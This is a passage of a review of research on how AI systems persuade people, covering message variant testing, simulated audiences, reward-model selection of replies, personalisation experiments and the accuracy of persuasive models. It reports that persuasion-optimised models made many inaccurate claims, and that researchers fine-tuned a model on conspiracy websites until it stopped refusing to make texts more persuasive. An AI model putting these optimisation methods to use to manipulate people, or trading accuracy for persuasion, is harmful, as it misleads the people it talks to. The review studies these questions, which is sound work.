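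Evidence is mixed on whether a single conversation affects how people judge later events. Two months after the Trump experiment, Costello and colleagues asked participants about a second attempt on his life. Those who had received the debunking conversation were less likely to think the truth would stay hidden. After the Kirk experiment, a similar follow-up found no effect on beliefs about a later church shooting, though general belief in conspiracy theories was about 3 points lower.

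Experiments on longer relationships are scarce, and most were not designed to answer this question. *Talk2AI* (Carrillo, Taietta and colleagues, 2026) provides data from 770 Italian adults who discussed one topic with the same model in four weekly sessions. The data could show whether people reported more or less change as the weeks passed. But every participant discussed their assigned topic with an AI, so there is no untreated group, and participants rated their own change of opinion. Of the 2,644 people who registered, 814 completed all four sessions. If the others left because they were bored or annoyed, the remaining participants would make repeated contact look more effective than it is.

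Other trials have studied companionship. *A Longitudinal Randomized Control Study of Companion Chatbot Use* (2025) assigned people to three weeks with the chatbot Replika or to an activity without AI, and checked daily that they were taking part. *Neural steering vectors reveal dose and exposure-dependent impacts of human-AI relationships* (2025) describes a trial in which 2,028 British adults talked to an AI for 5 to 10 minutes every weekday for four weeks, while a separate group of 1,506 had only one conversation in the month. Persuasion researchers need this comparison of repeated and single exposure.

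### What a months-long trial would have to measure

A trial of repeated persuasion would need to assign people at random to at least four groups:

- regular persuasive conversations with an AI about one issue
- one persuasive conversation with the AI, followed by neutral chats on the same schedule
- neutral chats only
- regular conversations with a skilled human persuader

The first two groups would show whether persuasion accumulates, and the third would be the control. The human persuaders are necessary because people might also change opinions far more in six months than in 14 minutes. Researchers would have to measure opinions before and after each conversation to separate its effect from the remaining effects of earlier ones. They would also have to measure them again several months after the last conversation.

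They would also have to measure behaviour directly. *Artificial intelligence can persuade people to take political actions* (2026) compared 15 combinations of model and conversation type, and the ones that changed attitudes most differed from the ones that changed behaviour most. In a second experiment, changes in attitude correlated strongly with how much people felt they had learned (0.85), but changes in behaviour did not (−0.16). Over several months, an AI whose main strength is finding relevant facts might therefore change people's stated attitudes without much changing their behaviour.

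The trusted-adviser argument needs a different test. Researchers could have an AI give one group of people accurate, useful help for months and then make one misleading recommendation. A second group would receive the same recommendation from an AI they had never used. If familiarity matters, the first group should follow the recommendation more often and check it less. Giving half of each group easy access to another adviser would test how much the AI's influence depends on people lacking a second opinion. The researchers would have to keep the stakes low and correct the falsehood promptly, so even from this trial they would learn little about decisions as serious as dismissing a colleague.

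Any long trial would also have to track the people who stop talking to the AI. Payment can keep participants in a study long after they would have closed the app at home, so researchers would need to see who continues once the payments end.

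## Rapid testing and optimisation of messages

A persuader can also improve between conversations through repeated variant testing. The persuader writes several versions of a message, shows each one to a random part of the audience, measures the responses and uses the most successful version as the starting point for the next set. Advertisers and political campaigns did this long before language models existed, but they had to pay people to write every version. A language model can write a thousand in minutes, so variant testing might make AI far more persuasive than any human team.

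### The gain from picking the best version

The gain from a test depends on how much the versions really differ, how accurately the test measures them and how many there are. Compared with an average version, the winner's expected gain is

σ × r × m(n).

Here σ is the standard deviation of the versions' true persuasive effects, r is the correlation between their measured and true effects, and m(n) is the expected maximum of n random draws from a standard normal distribution (a bell curve with mean 0 and standard deviation 1). The best of ten draws is 1.54 on average, and the best of a thousand is 3.24. The winner's measured effect is therefore about m(n) standard deviations above average, but because the measurements are imperfect, its true effect is only about r × m(n) standard deviations above average.

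Suppose, with invented numbers, that the true effects have a standard deviation of 1 percentage point, that people's answers on a 0 to 100 scale have a standard deviation of 25 points, and that the campaign can afford 10,000 respondents in all. If it tests ten versions, each gets 1,000 respondents, and the random error in each measured effect is 25 ÷ √1,000, or about 0.8 points. The correlation r is then 1 ÷ √(1² + 0.8²), or 0.78, and the expected gain is 1 × 0.78 × 1.54, or about 1.2 points.

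| Versions | Respondents per version | r | m(n) | Approximate gain (points) |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 5 | 2,000 | 0.87 | 1.16 | 1.0 |
| 10 | 1,000 | 0.78 | 1.54 | 1.2 |
| 20 | 500 | 0.67 | 1.87 | 1.25 |
| 100 | 100 | 0.37 | 2.51 | 0.9 |
| 1,000 | 10 | 0.13 | 3.24 | 0.4 |

Testing twenty versions of a message is hardly better than testing ten, and testing a thousand is worse than testing five. With only ten respondents per version, the highest score is mostly due to luck. The winning version would typically appear to be about 26 points better than average, when it is really 0.4 points better.

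The bottleneck is therefore collecting responses rather than writing messages. With 100,000 respondents, the campaign could gain about 2 points by testing 80 to 100 versions. It could also learn more from each respondent by asking for their opinion before and after the message, which removes much of the variation between people, or by dropping the worst versions early. Repeating the test with new versions adds a further gain each time, but only while those versions differ from each other as much as the first ones did.

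Even with perfect measurement, testing more versions brings diminishing returns. In this example, the best of a thousand versions would be about 3.2 points better than average, and the best of a million about 4.9 points better.

All this assumes that effects follow a bell curve, which someone who believes in large headroom might dispute. Perhaps one message in a thousand has an effect 20 points above the rest. If the campaign tested each of a thousand versions on ten respondents, it would pick that message only about a quarter of the time, because some ordinary version would usually score higher by chance. If it instead used half its respondents to test all the versions and the other half to retest the top hundred, it would find the message about 70 per cent of the time. Being able to write many versions cheaply would then be very valuable, so the value of cheap writing depends heavily on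 how the effects of real messages are distributed.

### Tests on voters and readers

Campaigns rarely publish their tests, but *How Experiments Help Campaigns Persuade Voters* (Hewitt, Broockman and colleagues, 2024) uses an archive from Swayable, a company that runs them. It covers 146 experiments from the 2018 and 2020 US elections, in which 51 campaigns tested 617 video advertisements on more than 500,000 people. All the advertisements supported Democrats or attacked Republicans. Respondents watched either an advertisement or an unrelated public service film, such as one about texting while driving, and then said how likely they were to vote for the candidate. The archive includes every eligible test, so campaigns could not withhold unfavourable results.

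| Elections | Average effect (points) | Standard deviation of true effects (points) | Average respondents per advertisement |
|---|---|---|---|
| 2018 | 2.3 | 1.4 | 479 |
| 2020, below presidential level | 1.2 | 0.5 | 348 |
| 2020, presidential | 0.8 | 0.3 | 717 |

(The article's text gives the first standard deviation as 1.5, which *Errata for How Experiments Help Campaigns Persuade Voters* corrects to 1.4.)

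These differences are small in absolute terms but large compared with the average effect, and advertisements are often 50 per cent better or worse than average. The gain from testing depends on the race. A typical experiment compared about four advertisements. If people's answers varied as much as in the illustration above, using the advertisement that tested best would have made a 2018 campaign's advertising about 40 per cent more effective, but a 2020 presidential campaign's only about 13 per cent. The true differences between presidential advertisements were so small that a test with 717 people for each would often have failed to identify the best one.

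A campaign could avoid paying for tests if general rules predicted which advertisements would work. Hewitt and colleagues had research assistants code features that academics and consultants consider important, such as whether an advertisement was negative, made people angry, cited new facts or used an ordinary person as the speaker. In 39 checks, only pushiness was a consistent predictor in every type of election where they measured it. Pushier advertisements improved a candidate's favourability more, but they did not reliably have a larger effect on vote choice. The main features together explained at most 39 per cent of the variation in effects on vote choice, according to the *Errata*, and in the presidential race they explained none.

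An AI could learn only a limited amount from past campaigns, because what worked in 2018 often failed in 2020. A language model might notice subtler patterns than a list of 30 features can capture, but without fresh tests it would still have to predict how voters will react in an election that has not happened yet.

Hewitt and colleagues calculate that a typical US Senate campaign should spend over 10 per cent of its media budget on testing. If a campaign moves a tenth of its budget from airtime to tests, its remaining advertisements must become about 11 per cent more effective for it to break even. Rich campaigns benefit most because they can show the winning advertisement to more people, so testing increases the influence of money.

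The calculation assumes that, outside the survey, differences between advertisements shrink in the same proportion as their average effect. This is a strong assumption because effects on real voters are only about a hundredth as large as those in the survey. Three of the eight authors worked at Swayable and a fourth had previously worked there, so there is some reason for caution about the finding that testing is cost-effective, although other researchers can check the deposited data.

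Online publishers can test headlines on real readers without paying for a survey, because they can record whether each visitor clicks. But they need a lot of visitors. *Ecological Evaluation of Persuasive Messages Using Google AdWords* (2012) compared two advertisement titles, one promising a "gentle knight" and the other a "valorous knight". The test reached about a thousand people in 48 hours for 17 euros and found no significant difference overall. The gentler version did better in one type of placement, but a search through several subgroups will often turn up a difference by chance. At a click rate of 1.83 per cent, a thousand people produce about 18 clicks. To detect a version that gets a fifth more clicks than its rival, the researchers would have needed more than 20,000 people for each.

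Matias, Munger and colleagues (2021) published *The Upworthy Research Archive*, which contains 32,487 experiments that the news site Upworthy ran from 2013 to 2015. In *Negativity drives online news consumption* (2023), Claire Robertson and colleagues analysed about 105,000 versions of headlines from the archive, which readers had seen more than 370 million times. Each additional negative word in a headline of average length raised the click rate by 2.3 per cent, which would turn 154 clicks per 10,000 views into about 158.

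With hundreds of millions of views, a publisher can detect such a small advantage and use it in every story. But a click only shows that the headline attracted attention, and the reader may finish the article with the same beliefs. An AI that optimised for clicks could become excellent at getting people to start reading without getting better at changing their minds.

### Simulated audiences

If testing is limited by the number of responses, the persuader could replace the respondents with a simulated audience, a language model that predicts how people would respond to a message. The persuader might describe a 45-year-old teacher from Ohio, show the model the message and ask how she would answer, or just ask the model which of two messages would work better. Predictions take little compute, so r no longer falls as the number of versions rises.

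In the illustration above, a simulator whose predictions had a correlation of 0.4 with the true effects would make AI's ability to write many versions useful. Choosing the version it rated highest out of a thousand would gain 1 × 0.4 × 3.24, or about 1.3 points, slightly more than the best test with 10,000 real people. If the simulator instead picked 20 of the thousand and the campaign tested those on its 10,000 respondents, the total gain would be about 2.1 points.

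Whether a correlation of 0.4 is realistic depends on what the simulator has to predict. *Predicting Results of Social Science Experiments Using Large Language Models* (Hewitt, Ashokkumar and colleagues, 2024) reports the most encouraging result. GPT-4 simulated the participants in 70 US survey experiments with 476 measured effects, and its predictions correlated at 0.85 with the real results. The correlation was 0.90 for unpublished studies, which could not have been in the model's training data.

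However, those effects came from experiments on many different subjects. It is much easier to predict that one kind of treatment has a large effect and another almost none than to rank 20 appeals for the same candidate. The same study found lower accuracy in megastudies, which compare many treatments aimed at a single outcome. Choosing between versions of a message is more like a megastudy, so 0.85 is probably far too optimistic for r.

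Simulating particular people is harder still. Peng, Gui and colleagues (2025), in *A Mega-Study of Digital Twins Reveals Strengths, Weaknesses and Opportunities for Further Improvement*, ran 19 studies in which language models used detailed information about individual members of a US panel to act as their "digital twins". The correlation between a person's answers and their twin's was only about 0.2. The twins were less accurate on political questions than on social ones, and for people with less education, lower incomes or stronger political views. Errors about individuals can cancel out in an average, so poor imitations of individual voters could still give a useful prediction for the electorate. But if the model misjudges a whole group in the same way, simulating more members of that group will not correct the error.

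Selection makes any such errors worse. Suppose the simulator's score for each version is the true effect plus a random error. The version with the highest score will usually have both a good true effect and an error in its favour, and the weaker the simulator, the more of the winner's lead is error. That share is 1 − r², where r is the correlation between the scores and the true effects, so with a correlation of 0.4, about 84 per cent of the lead is error. The campaign in the illustration would expect a gain of about 8 points and get 1.3.

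A simulator may make the same mistake every time, whereas the errors from real respondents vary between samples. If it overrates messages that cite official statistics, for example, a program that keeps rewriting a message to raise its score will fill it with statistics. The correlation that researchers measured on ordinary messages may not hold for such unusual ones. A campaign can limit the damage by regularly testing the highest-scoring messages on real people, but then it needs respondents again.

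### Choosing replies during a conversation

*The Levers of Political Persuasion with Conversational AI*, the largest study of what makes AI persuasive, tested a specialised simulator of this kind on live conversations. It reports three experiments with 76,977 British adults, 19 language models and 707 political issues, in which conversations lasted nine minutes on average. The researchers measured changes of opinion much as in the contests with human experts. They varied the model's size, training and instructions, and the information it had about the person.

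To train a model to persuade, the researchers first had to find out which replies worked. They took 56,283 conversations from the first experiment and cut each one off at different points. They then trained a version of GPT-4o as a reward model, a program that scores another model's output. It read each unfinished conversation and predicted how persuasive it would turn out to be. It also predicted what the person would write next, whether they would give the latest message a thumbs up, and how they would rate the conversation for enjoyment, learning, argument quality and empathy. These extra tasks made the reward model less likely to learn accidental features of the data.

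The reward model works as a judge during the conversation:

1. The participant sends a message.
2. The persuading model writes at least 12 possible replies.
3. The reward model reads the conversation so far and predicts how persuasive each reply would be.
4. The participant receives the reply with the highest score and never sees the others.

The persuading model itself does not change. All the improvement comes from using a simulated audience at every turn to test and choose among messages the model might have produced anyway.

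This worked well with two open models, Llama 3.1 8B and the much larger Llama 3.1 405B. Across both models, the average effect rose by 2.3 points from a baseline of 7.3, or by about a third. The study's headline figure of 51 per cent is the maximum gain from post-training. The small model, which can run on a laptop, rose from about 6 points to about 9, making it at least as persuasive as the August 2024 version of GPT-4o.

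The gain was much smaller for models that companies had already trained extensively, such as GPT-4.5 and Grok 3. On average, they improved by 0.6 points from a baseline of 9.8. In the second experiment, the reward model made no measurable difference to them. According to an earlier version of *The Levers of Political Persuasion with Conversational AI*, it added 0.8 points in the third experiment, when it had 20 replies to choose from.

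The researchers suggest that these models write more consistent replies, so the reward model has less to choose between. In the formula, this means σ is small, and even a perfect judge would gain little by picking the best of 12 replies. The reward model might also have been worse at judging good replies than poor ones. The size of the gain can't be used to tell these explanations apart, because it depends on the product of σ and r. The researchers also think their method understates what is possible, because all the candidates in a conversation followed the same instructions. Candidates that used different strategies would have varied more.

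### Learning from successful conversations

A simpler way to train a persuader is supervised fine-tuning, in which the model learns to imitate successful conversations. The researchers predicted each person's rating after a conversation from their first rating, the issue, and characteristics such as age and party. They selected the quarter of conversations in which people had moved furthest beyond that prediction, and trained the Llama models on about 9,000 of them. The models became only 0.3 points more persuasive, which could easily be due to chance.

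The selection formula suggests one reason. Each conversation had a single listener, so each version was tested on only one person. With the numbers from the earlier illustration, r would be 0.04, and the best quarter of conversations would truly be about 0.05 points more persuasive than average. Adjusting for people's characteristics would reduce the noise, but even halving it would raise the advantage to only about 0.1 points. The models may simply have been imitating conversations with easily persuaded people. A reward model can do better with the same kind of data because it learns what thousands of conversations have in common, which partly averages out the luck in each one.

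A smaller experiment found the opposite pattern. In *Successive Training Stages and Large Language Model Persuasion*, Dalmiere, Marchand and colleagues (2026) started with a version of Llama 3.1 8B that other developers had altered to refuse fewer requests. It still refused to make texts more persuasive, so they trained it on conspiracy websites until it complied. They then trained it on persuasive arguments, and finally on pairs of arguments for the same claim, teaching it to prefer the one that had changed people's ratings more.

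The researchers divided 835 Americans among these three models, GPT-4 and a neutral text. Training on persuasive arguments made the model 0.30 standard deviations more persuasive than conspiracy training alone did. The final stage added only 0.03, which was not statistically significant.

The two studies differ too much to contradict each other directly. Dalmiere and colleagues used written texts, not conversations, and their baseline was a model that had just been trained on conspiracy websites, which may have been easy to improve. They also found no difference between GPT-4 and the neutral text, so the texts may have been generally unpersuasive, or the experiment too small to detect modest effects. They chose training settings by having another language model check whether the output was coherent, not whether it was persuasive, so the final stage might do more with settings chosen for persuasion.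 Still, neither study supports the idea that a developer can reliably make a model more persuasive just by giving it data on what worked.

### Instructions, model size and product updates

Changing a model's instructions is much cheaper than training it, and can increase its persuasiveness more. *The Levers of Political Persuasion with Conversational AI* compared a basic instruction to be as persuasive as possible with seven specific strategies. Telling the model to concentrate on facts and evidence raised its persuasive effect from 8.3 points to 10.6, a gain of 27 per cent. The next best strategy added 1.4 points. Two techniques that human canvassers use, listening at length before arguing and appealing to the person's own moral values, did worse than the basic instruction. The researchers note that these techniques may work better for humans, for instance because people see AI as less empathetic.

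As in the contest with human experts, strategies that produced more fact-checkable claims tended to be more persuasive. Each additional claim was associated with about 0.3 points more persuasion. This only partly explains the reward model's success. With the Llama models, it added just 1.15 claims per conversation, which at that rate would account for about 0.35 of the 2.3 points gained. The rest must have come from something else, perhaps the relevance of the claims or how well a reply answered the person.

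Persuasiveness increased less with model size than some might expect. A tenfold increase in the computation used to train a model was associated with a gain of 1.6 points. The gain was 1.8 points among models that the researchers had post-trained identically, so size does seem to help, but they found no reliable relationship among the companies' own models. Personalisation, or fitting messages to individuals, added 0.4 points on average.

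The clearest evidence of how much post-training matters is a comparison of two versions of GPT-4o that were probably the same size. The March 2025 version was 3.5 points more persuasive than the August 2024 version. The researchers estimated that even a hundredfold increase in computation would add only 3.2 points. The update also increased persuasiveness far more than their own reward model did for similar systems. They could not see what OpenAI had changed, so they could not tell which part of the training was responsible. But the comparison shows that a product update can make a model considerably more persuasive, whether or not anybody intended it.

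### Accuracy and the combined effect

In the same experiments, the changes that made models more persuasive usually made them less accurate. A version of GPT-4o with web access checked 466,769 claims and rated 81 per cent of them accurate. On a sample of messages, its ratings agreed well with those of two professional fact-checkers. The newer GPT-4o's claims were rated accurate 62 per cent of the time when it concentrated on facts and 78 per cent when it used other strategies. Its claims were also about 13 points less likely to be accurate than the older version's. The reward model lowered the Llama models' accuracy by about 2 points.

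False claims do not seem to have caused the extra persuasion. When the researchers told the large Llama model to use made-up information, it made slightly more false claims but was no more persuasive. Conditions with more false claims were also no more persuasive once the researchers controlled for the total number of claims. AISI, the government institute that led the study, suggests that a model pushed to produce many facts may run out of reliable ones and start using weaker ones.

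If so, a developer might keep most of the persuasiveness while removing the falsehoods, for example by adding a fact-checker to the loop. But a developer who selected only for persuasion would have no reason to do this. The reward model's training did not penalise false claims, so accuracy could fall without lowering the score it gave.

Finally, the researchers estimated what would happen if someone combined the best model, instructions, training and personal information. The most successful combination in the data would have owed part of its result to luck, so they used one part of the data to predict which conversations would be most persuasive and another part to measure their effect. The 500 conversations with the highest predictions had an average effect of 15.9 points, compared with 9.4 across all conditions. Among people who initially disagreed with the policy, the effect was 26.1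 points. The models made 22.5 claims per conversation in these conditions, and 30 per cent of the claims were inaccurate.

The improvement from 9.4 to 15.9 is substantial, but part of it comes from avoiding the weak models and poor strategies included in the average. Someone who already used a leading model and told it to focus on facts would gain less. The estimate also reflects one round of optimisation by a research team. A company that repeated the process for years, with new conversations each time, might do considerably better, or its replies might become too similar for further selection to help.

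Organisations that already talk to enormous numbers of people are best placed to find out. In the earlier illustration, testing a thousand versions on 10 million respondents instead of 10,000 would gain 3.1 points instead of 0.4. A popular chatbot could reach that many people quickly, but its developer would mostly see whether users continued the conversation, clicked a link or bought something. To optimise for changed opinions, the developer would have to ask users what they believed before and after. To optimise for changes that last for months, it would also have to wait months for each round of results.

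## Modelling individual psychology

Personalisation aims to send each person the message that works best on them, whereas variant testing finds the one that works best on the audience as a whole. Campaigns could rarely afford to personalise messages by hand, but a language model can write a separate one for every voter. The gain in persuasiveness depends on how differently people respond to the same messages and how well a model can predict those differences.

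### Three depths of personalisation

A city might want to persuade a woman called Carol to support a charge for driving into the centre. A persuader with only demographic information might know that she is a 52-year-old nurse who votes Labour, and so mention that traffic delays ambulances. A persuader that had inferred her personality or values might know that she is cautious and cares a lot about fairness. An assistant she had talked to for two years could have a much more detailed model of her, including that her son has asthma, that a planning dispute made her distrust the council, and that she tends to change her mind only after checking the figures herself.

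Researchers have tested demographic personalisation most thoroughly, although Hölbling and colleagues found only one study in their review that explicitly personalised its messages. Researchers have also tailored messages to personality and values, but they usually used questionnaires to learn people's traits, which a real persuader would often have to infer. This seems feasible. *The persuasive effects of political microtargeting* (Simchon, Edwards and Lewandowsky, 2024) cites research in which a program used 300 Facebook likes to judge people's personalities more accurately than their spouses did. No published experiment seems to have tested a detailed model of a person built from a long history of conversations with an assistant.

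### How much targeting can gain

Suppose an audience consists of two equal groups, and a campaign has two messages with these effects, in percentage points:

| | Message A | Message B |
|---|---|---|
| Group 1 | 6 | 2 |
| Group 2 | 2 | 6 |

If the campaign sends everyone the same message, the average effect is 4 points. If it always sends people the better message for their group, the average is 6, so even perfect knowledge of who belongs to which group adds only 2 points. If it chooses correctly 70 per cent of the time, the average is

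0.7 × 6 + 0.3 × 2 = 4.8 points.

That is 40 per cent of the possible gain. A campaign that guessed by tossing a coin would gain nothing.

The most personalisation can add is the average effect of giving each person the message that works best on them, minus the average effect of giving everyone the single best message. If the same message works best on everyone, the gain is zero, however well the persuader knows them.

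Tailoring can also make a campaign less persuasive when one message is better overall. Suppose message A moves the groups by 6 and 4 points, and message B moves them by 2 and 5. Sending A to everyone gives an average of 5 points, and perfect targeting gives 5.5, but targeting based on guesses that are right 70 per cent of the time gives only 4.75. *Persuasion with Large Language Models* (2024), a survey, argues that a personalised approach has strictly more options than a generic one, so the useful question is which kind of personalisation works best and by how much. This is true of an ideal persuader, who would send A to everyone when unsure, but a model instructed to tailor its message may do so even when A would work better for everyone on average.

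Tailoring political advertisements to individuals may add little to their effect. Jacobs-Harukawa (2021), in *Does Microtargeting Work?*, notes that research consistently finds the effects of political advertisements to be small and uniform. Ben Tappin and colleagues found some advantage from targeting in a 2023 study, but MIT News reports that they gained as much by using one attribute as by combining several, which MIT Sloan says included ideology, age and moral values.

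### GPT-4 with six personal details

*On the conversational persuasiveness of GPT-4* seemed to show that a language model could personalise its arguments well with very little information. In the experiment, 900 Americans took part in 600 debates. They first gave their gender, age, ethnicity, education, employment status and political affiliation. Software then randomly assigned each of them a topic, a side to argue and an opponent, who was either GPT-4 or another person. Some opponents could see the participant's six details and others could not. Participants rated their agreement with the proposition from 1 to 5 before and after the ten-minute debate.

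People who debated the personalised GPT-4 had 81.2 per cent higher odds of agreeing more with their opponent afterwards than people in ordinary debates between humans. The figure of 64.4 per cent comes from converting odds of 1.812 to 1 into a probability, which is 1.812 ÷ 2.812. It means that if one person debates the personalised GPT-4 and another debates a human, and the two opponents are not equally persuasive, GPT-4 is the more persuasive one about 64 per cent of the time. Without the personal details, GPT-4 had no clear advantage over humans. Humans who saw the details did no better than those who didn't, but they had no extra time to work out how to use them.

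The 64.4 per cent figure compares GPT-4 with people, so it doesn't measure how much personalisation helped. That requires comparing GPT-4 with the details and GPT-4 without them. The odds were 48.7 per cent higher with the details, but the confidence interval runs from 2.9 per cent lower to 127.6 per cent higher. The original article reported this difference as statistically significant. In September 2026, the journal published an *Author Correction* by Salvi, Horta Ribeiro and colleagues (2026), which attributed that result to a calculation error and changed the P value from 0.04 to 0.07. Personalisation may have helped considerably, but the experiment was too small to rule out that it did nothing.

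The evidence is also weaker for strongly held views. Salvi and colleagues divided their topics into three sets by how far a separate group of Americans was from neutral on each. An earlier working paper, *On the Conversational Persuasiveness of Large Language Models* (Salvi, Horta Ribeiro and colleagues, 2024), gives keeping the penny in circulation as an example of a topic on which opinions are weak, and considering race in college admissions as one on which they are strong. On the strong-opinion topics, the personalised GPT-4's advantage over humans was not statistically significant. Personal details may be little help against firm convictions, but the estimate was still 64.2 per cent higher odds, and each set contained only a third of the debates. The researchers' originally planned analysis found a significant advantage in all three sets.

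If the personal details did help, they probably changed which arguments GPT-4 used. Salvi and colleagues found almost no difference in writing style between the personalised and ordinary versions, and they suspect that the personalised one raised different issues. The choice of argument may have been unusually important because they had told GPT-4 to write only one or two sentences at each stage. In the later contests with human experts, AI made so many claims that even a generic case probably included at least one that would appeal to almost any given person.

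### Messages tailored to demographics

*Evaluating the persuasive influence of political microtargeting with large language models* (Hackenburg and Margetts, 2024) describes a much larger test of microtargeting, the tailoring of political messages to individuals or narrow groups. The researchers asked 8,587 Americans for ten details about themselves, including age, religion, occupation and party. GPT-4 then wrote messages of about 200 words, each supporting one of four policy positions. Some people read a generic message, some read one tailored to between one and nine of their own details, and some read one tailored to incorrect details. A control group read no message.

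The generic messages had an average effect of 6.2 points, the correctly tailored ones 4.8 and the wrongly tailored ones 3.1. The overall difference between the generic and correctly tailored messages could be due to chance, but on two of the four issues, sanctions on China and support for NATO, the generic message did significantly better. Each extra detail given to GPT-4 added an estimated 0.13 points, which was not statistically significant.

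These averages suggest that telling GPT-4 to tailor its messages made them less persuasive, and that giving it the right details made up for only part of the loss. Hackenburg and Margetts say this may be because the model reduces a group such as Democrats to a single typical opinion and writes something stereotyped or off-putting. Another possible reason is that the best arguments on these issues are the same for most people.

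Argyle, Busby and colleagues (2025) also report in *Testing theories of political persuasion using AI* that microtargeted messages on controversial US issues were not clearly more persuasive than a generic message.

### Messages tailored to personality and values

Experiments on psychological traits have been more favourable to personalisation. In *The potential of generative AI for personalized persuasion at scale*, Matz, Teeny and colleagues (2024) had GPT-3 write one iPhone advertisement for someone "extraverted and enthusiastic" and another for someone "reserved and quiet". The more extraverted people were, the more they tended to prefer the extraverted version. Tailoring to openness also worked, but tailoring to agreeableness did not. The researchers also had ChatGPT write speeches on climate change that appealed to different moral values. People who cared more about fairness, loyalty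 or authority preferred the matching speech, but caring more about purity or about protecting others from harm made no clear difference.

Matz and colleagues also ran a stricter test, in which each person saw only one of two phone advertisements and one of two speeches. People still rated a message as more effective if it matched their personality or politics, but matching did not measurably increase the amount they said they would pay for the phone or donate to the politician.

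Simchon and colleagues asked British participants to rate political advertisements, including some that ChatGPT had rewritten for people high or low in openness to experience. Participants rated advertisements slightly lower when they were a poor match. For ChatGPT's versions, each standard deviation of mismatch lowered the rating by about 0.03 on a five-point scale. The researchers argue that small effects matter when advertisements reach many people. In their simulation, replacing a typical mismatch with a perfect match moved 2,490 people in every 100,000 above the midpoint of the scale.

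Those 2,490 people would have rated an advertisement as more persuasive than not, but it would not necessarily have changed their minds. Simchon and colleagues defend the measure by citing a correlation of 0.41 between such ratings and people's attitudes or intentions. That correlation is moderate, so the 2,490 people cannot be counted as votes.

Tailoring can work even when people know about it. Matz and colleagues told some participants that an AI had written the advertisements for particular personalities, and found no sign that this weakened their preference for the ones that matched their own. *Warning people that they are being microtargeted fails to eliminate persuasive advantage* (Carrella, Simchon and colleagues, 2025) reports a similar result for pop-up warnings on political advertisements.

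### Why the results differ

The studies seem to disagree largely because they asked different questions.

| Study | Information | Format | Main comparison | Main outcome |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Salvi and colleagues | Six personal details | Live debate | Human debaters | Agreement |
| Hackenburg and Margetts | One to nine personal details | 200-word message | Generic AI message | Attitude |
| Matz and colleagues | Personality, values or politics | Advertisement or speech | Mostly messages for other kinds of people | Mostly ratings of the message |
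| Simchon and colleagues | Openness | Political advertisement | Advertisements that matched less well | Ratings of the message |

The choice of comparison can make the same tailoring look twice as effective. In the first example with two groups, people who get the right message move 4 points further than people who get the wrong one, but only 2 points further than people move on average when everyone gets the same message. A study that compares matching with mismatching messages can therefore find a much larger benefit than a campaign would gain from tailoring.

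The apparent benefit of tailoring also depends on how persuasive the generic message is. In their last study, which they present as further evidence for personalisation, Matz and colleagues did compare tailored advertisements with generic ones, but they just asked ChatGPT for a short advertisement for the product to produce the generic versions. Hackenburg and Margetts told GPT-4 to act as an expert in political persuasion and to choose its arguments, tone and style strategically, which probably made its generic messages more persuasive.

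*The Levers of Political Persuasion with Conversational AI* found that personalisation added only 0.4 points in conversations, although Hackenburg and Margetts had thought it might be more useful there than in a single message. One possible reason is that even a generic persuader can learn about someone from their replies, which makes information from before the conversation less valuable.

Some of the disagreement is about outcomes, because people may like a message that seems written for them without acting on it. *Sensed but Not Told* (2026), a study of persuasion by AI that adapts to people's hidden physiological signals, describes earlier experiments in which a chatbot asked for charitable donations. Varying the chatbot's emotional language or apparent personality affected trust and empathy but did not consistently affect donations.

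The most contentious explanation is the depth of the information. Jacob Teeny and Sandra Matz, two of the researchers behind the personality experiments, argued that the null result on microtargeting was to be expected because the experiment used simple demographics rather than rich psychological characteristics. In *Reply to Teeny and Matz* (2024), Hackenburg and Margetts call this argument puzzling, since decades of research show that characteristics such as party, race and age strongly shape political attitudes. They add that these are the details campaigns actually have. This is a good defence of their experiment as a test of what campaigns can do now, but an assistant that has talked to someone for years would have a great deal of information about that person that no campaign has.

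### Whether a deeper model would do better

People who expect more from personalisation say that studies using shallow profiles cannot show how well a detailed model of each person would work, and a simple example supports them. Suppose that half the people in every demographic group move by 10 points after message A and not at all after message B, while the other half do the reverse. Both messages then have an average effect of 5 points in every group, so demographic targeting gains nothing. A persuader that knew which half each person belonged to could send everyone the message that works on them and move them by 10 points. Researchers who compared only group averages would see the same effect in every group and might conclude that personalisation had nothing to offer.

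This pattern would be hard to notice in existing data, because nobody can observe how the same person would have responded to the other message. The varied responses would make final ratings only slightly more spread out. If the standard deviation of ratings is normally 25 points, it would rise to about 25.5. With a thousand people in each group, a difference that small could easily be due to chance.

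Chatbots could also collect much better information about people than the experiments used. *Lies, Damned Lies, and Distributional Language Statistics* points out that they can ask questions, remember the answers and use them over long-running interactions. Newer models may also make better use of this information. When Matz and colleagues gave ChatGPT a fuller personality profile, it addressed the traits one after another instead of combining them, so the researchers used only each person's most distinctive trait. Hackenburg and Margetts, who tested one model with one set of instructions in 2023, suggest treating their result as a lower bound.

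Sceptics reply that if every disappointing result is blamed on a shallow profile, no experiment so far could count against deep personalisation, but none supports it either. Adding more attributes to profiles has not yet reliably made messages more persuasive. Close relationships are another reason for doubt, since a husband may have 30 years of conversations to draw on and still be unable to change his wife's vote.

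The comparison with a marriage is only suggestive, because most spouses are not skilled persuaders and have usually heard each other's arguments many times. A better reason for doubt is that much of the useful information may be easy to get without a long history. In the experiments on conspiracy theories, the AI asked people why they believed them, then responded to those reasons. Two years of chat logs might add little to the answers to a direct question, although people do not always know or admit what would change their minds.

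Even if people's responses differ a lot, a model has to predict the differences accurately for tailoring to help much. Suppose a persuader has ten messages that are equally good on average, and their effects on any one person have a standard deviation of 2 points. By the formula for picking the best version, perfect predictions would gain 2 × 1.54, or about 3.1 points. Predictions with a correlation of only 0.2 with the true effects would gain 0.6 points. Peng and colleagues found a correlation of roughly 0.2 between people's answers and those of their digital twins, though predicting answers is not quite the same task as predicting a message's effects. To gain 2 points, the persuader would need a correlation of about 0.65.

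Research published in 2026 has moved towards using richer information about people. *Learning to Retrieve User History and Generate User Profiles* (2026) uses people's past activity to build profiles for predicting what will persuade them. Better predictions are a necessary step, but they do not show that an AI could use the profiles to change more minds. *How topic content shapes LLM personality-tailored persuasion* still concerns personality, and an unauthorised field experiment on Reddit drew on users' posting histories rather than private conversations with an assistant. It therefore remains a conjecture that deep personalisation would make AI more persuasive, and the null results from shallow profiles are only weak evidence against it.

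### An experiment that could decide

A decisive experiment would recruit people who had used an assistant for at least a year and were willing to share their conversations. Researchers would randomly assign them to talk about a policy with one of the following:

- an AI with no information about them, using the best generic instructions available
- the same AI with their demographic details
- the same AI with the results of a personality and values questionnaire
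- the same AI with their full conversation history
- the same AI with the history of someone else of similar age, education and politics
- an AI that chatted about a neutral topic, as the control

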